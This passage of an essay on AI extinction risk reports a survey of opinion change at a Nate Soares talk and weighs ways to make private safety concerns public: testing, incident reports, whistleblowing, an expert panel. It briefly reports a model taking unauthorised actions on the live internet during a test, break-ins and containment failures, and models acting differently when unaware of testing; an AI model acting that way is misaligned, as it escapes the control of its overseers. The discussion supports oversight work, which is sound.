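On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

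About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Each chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down |
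|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The audience was not typical, because these people had chosen to attend an evening talk on why everyone will die. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed with the one-sentence statement of 2023, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. There was no control group, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted a week. Some people may have felt obliged to give the speaker a higher number, even anonymously. One of the two people reporting the results was the speaker whose persuasiveness they measured.

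The pattern in the table still deserves attention. After about an hour with one advocate, newcomers changed their minds the most and gained the most confidence in their answers. The experts barely moved, but there were only ten of them, so the 20% who went down were two people. A persuasive speaker on either side can leave people more confident than an hour's learning justifies.

Neither study tested the effect of insider status. Soares spoke as president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is not an AI company, and Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines but not the source of the warning. A direct test would show people the same warning and attribute it at random to an engineer, an executive, a professor or a campaigner.

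### Turning private concern into public evidence

If politicians and voters are to make the decision, they need evidence they can check. The public can't yet check, for example, the November 2026 Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their strongest internal models were unsafe to release.

| Method | What it could establish about those models | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
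| Independent testing with access | Whether outsiders also find them hard to contain | How they behave when they don't suspect a test; what later models will do |
| Published incident reports | That a particular failure happened, and how | How often failures go unnoticed or unreported |
| Protected disclosure | What staff saw, wrote and told their managers | Whether their fears are correct |
| An international expert panel | What the published evidence supports, and where experts disagree | Anything the companies keep secret |

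Independent testing would do the most to settle the matter. The British institute has already shown its value by reporting that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. But testers usually need the company's permission, and the company may control what they publish, as when Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. A law could guarantee testers access and let them, or a regulator, decide what has to stay secret.

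Incident reports are most useful when they include how thoroughly the company searched. Anthropic reported four break-ins and said it had searched about 481 million transcripts, which is much more informative than the count alone. Companies have an obvious reason to play down their failures, and Anthropic's first account of its own failures was milder than its second. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, but the state keeps the reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymised summaries.

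Whistleblower protection matters most when a company won't report a problem itself. It works best for claims that others can check, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's claim about Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India. An employee who gives a regulator the results of a failed containment test provides much better evidence than one who says colleagues are frightened.

The governments at Bletchley commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contribute, countries and international bodies nominate an advisory panel, and the report makes no policy recommendations, which should limit any bias from having so prominent a warner as chair. The report follows Collins and Evans's division closely, describing the evidence and leaving the choice to governments. It is slow, though, and AI had overcome some of the limits listed in the 2026 edition before the year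 ended. Shorter updates between editions would help, but experts working from published evidence will always learn about an unreleased model after the company's own staff do.
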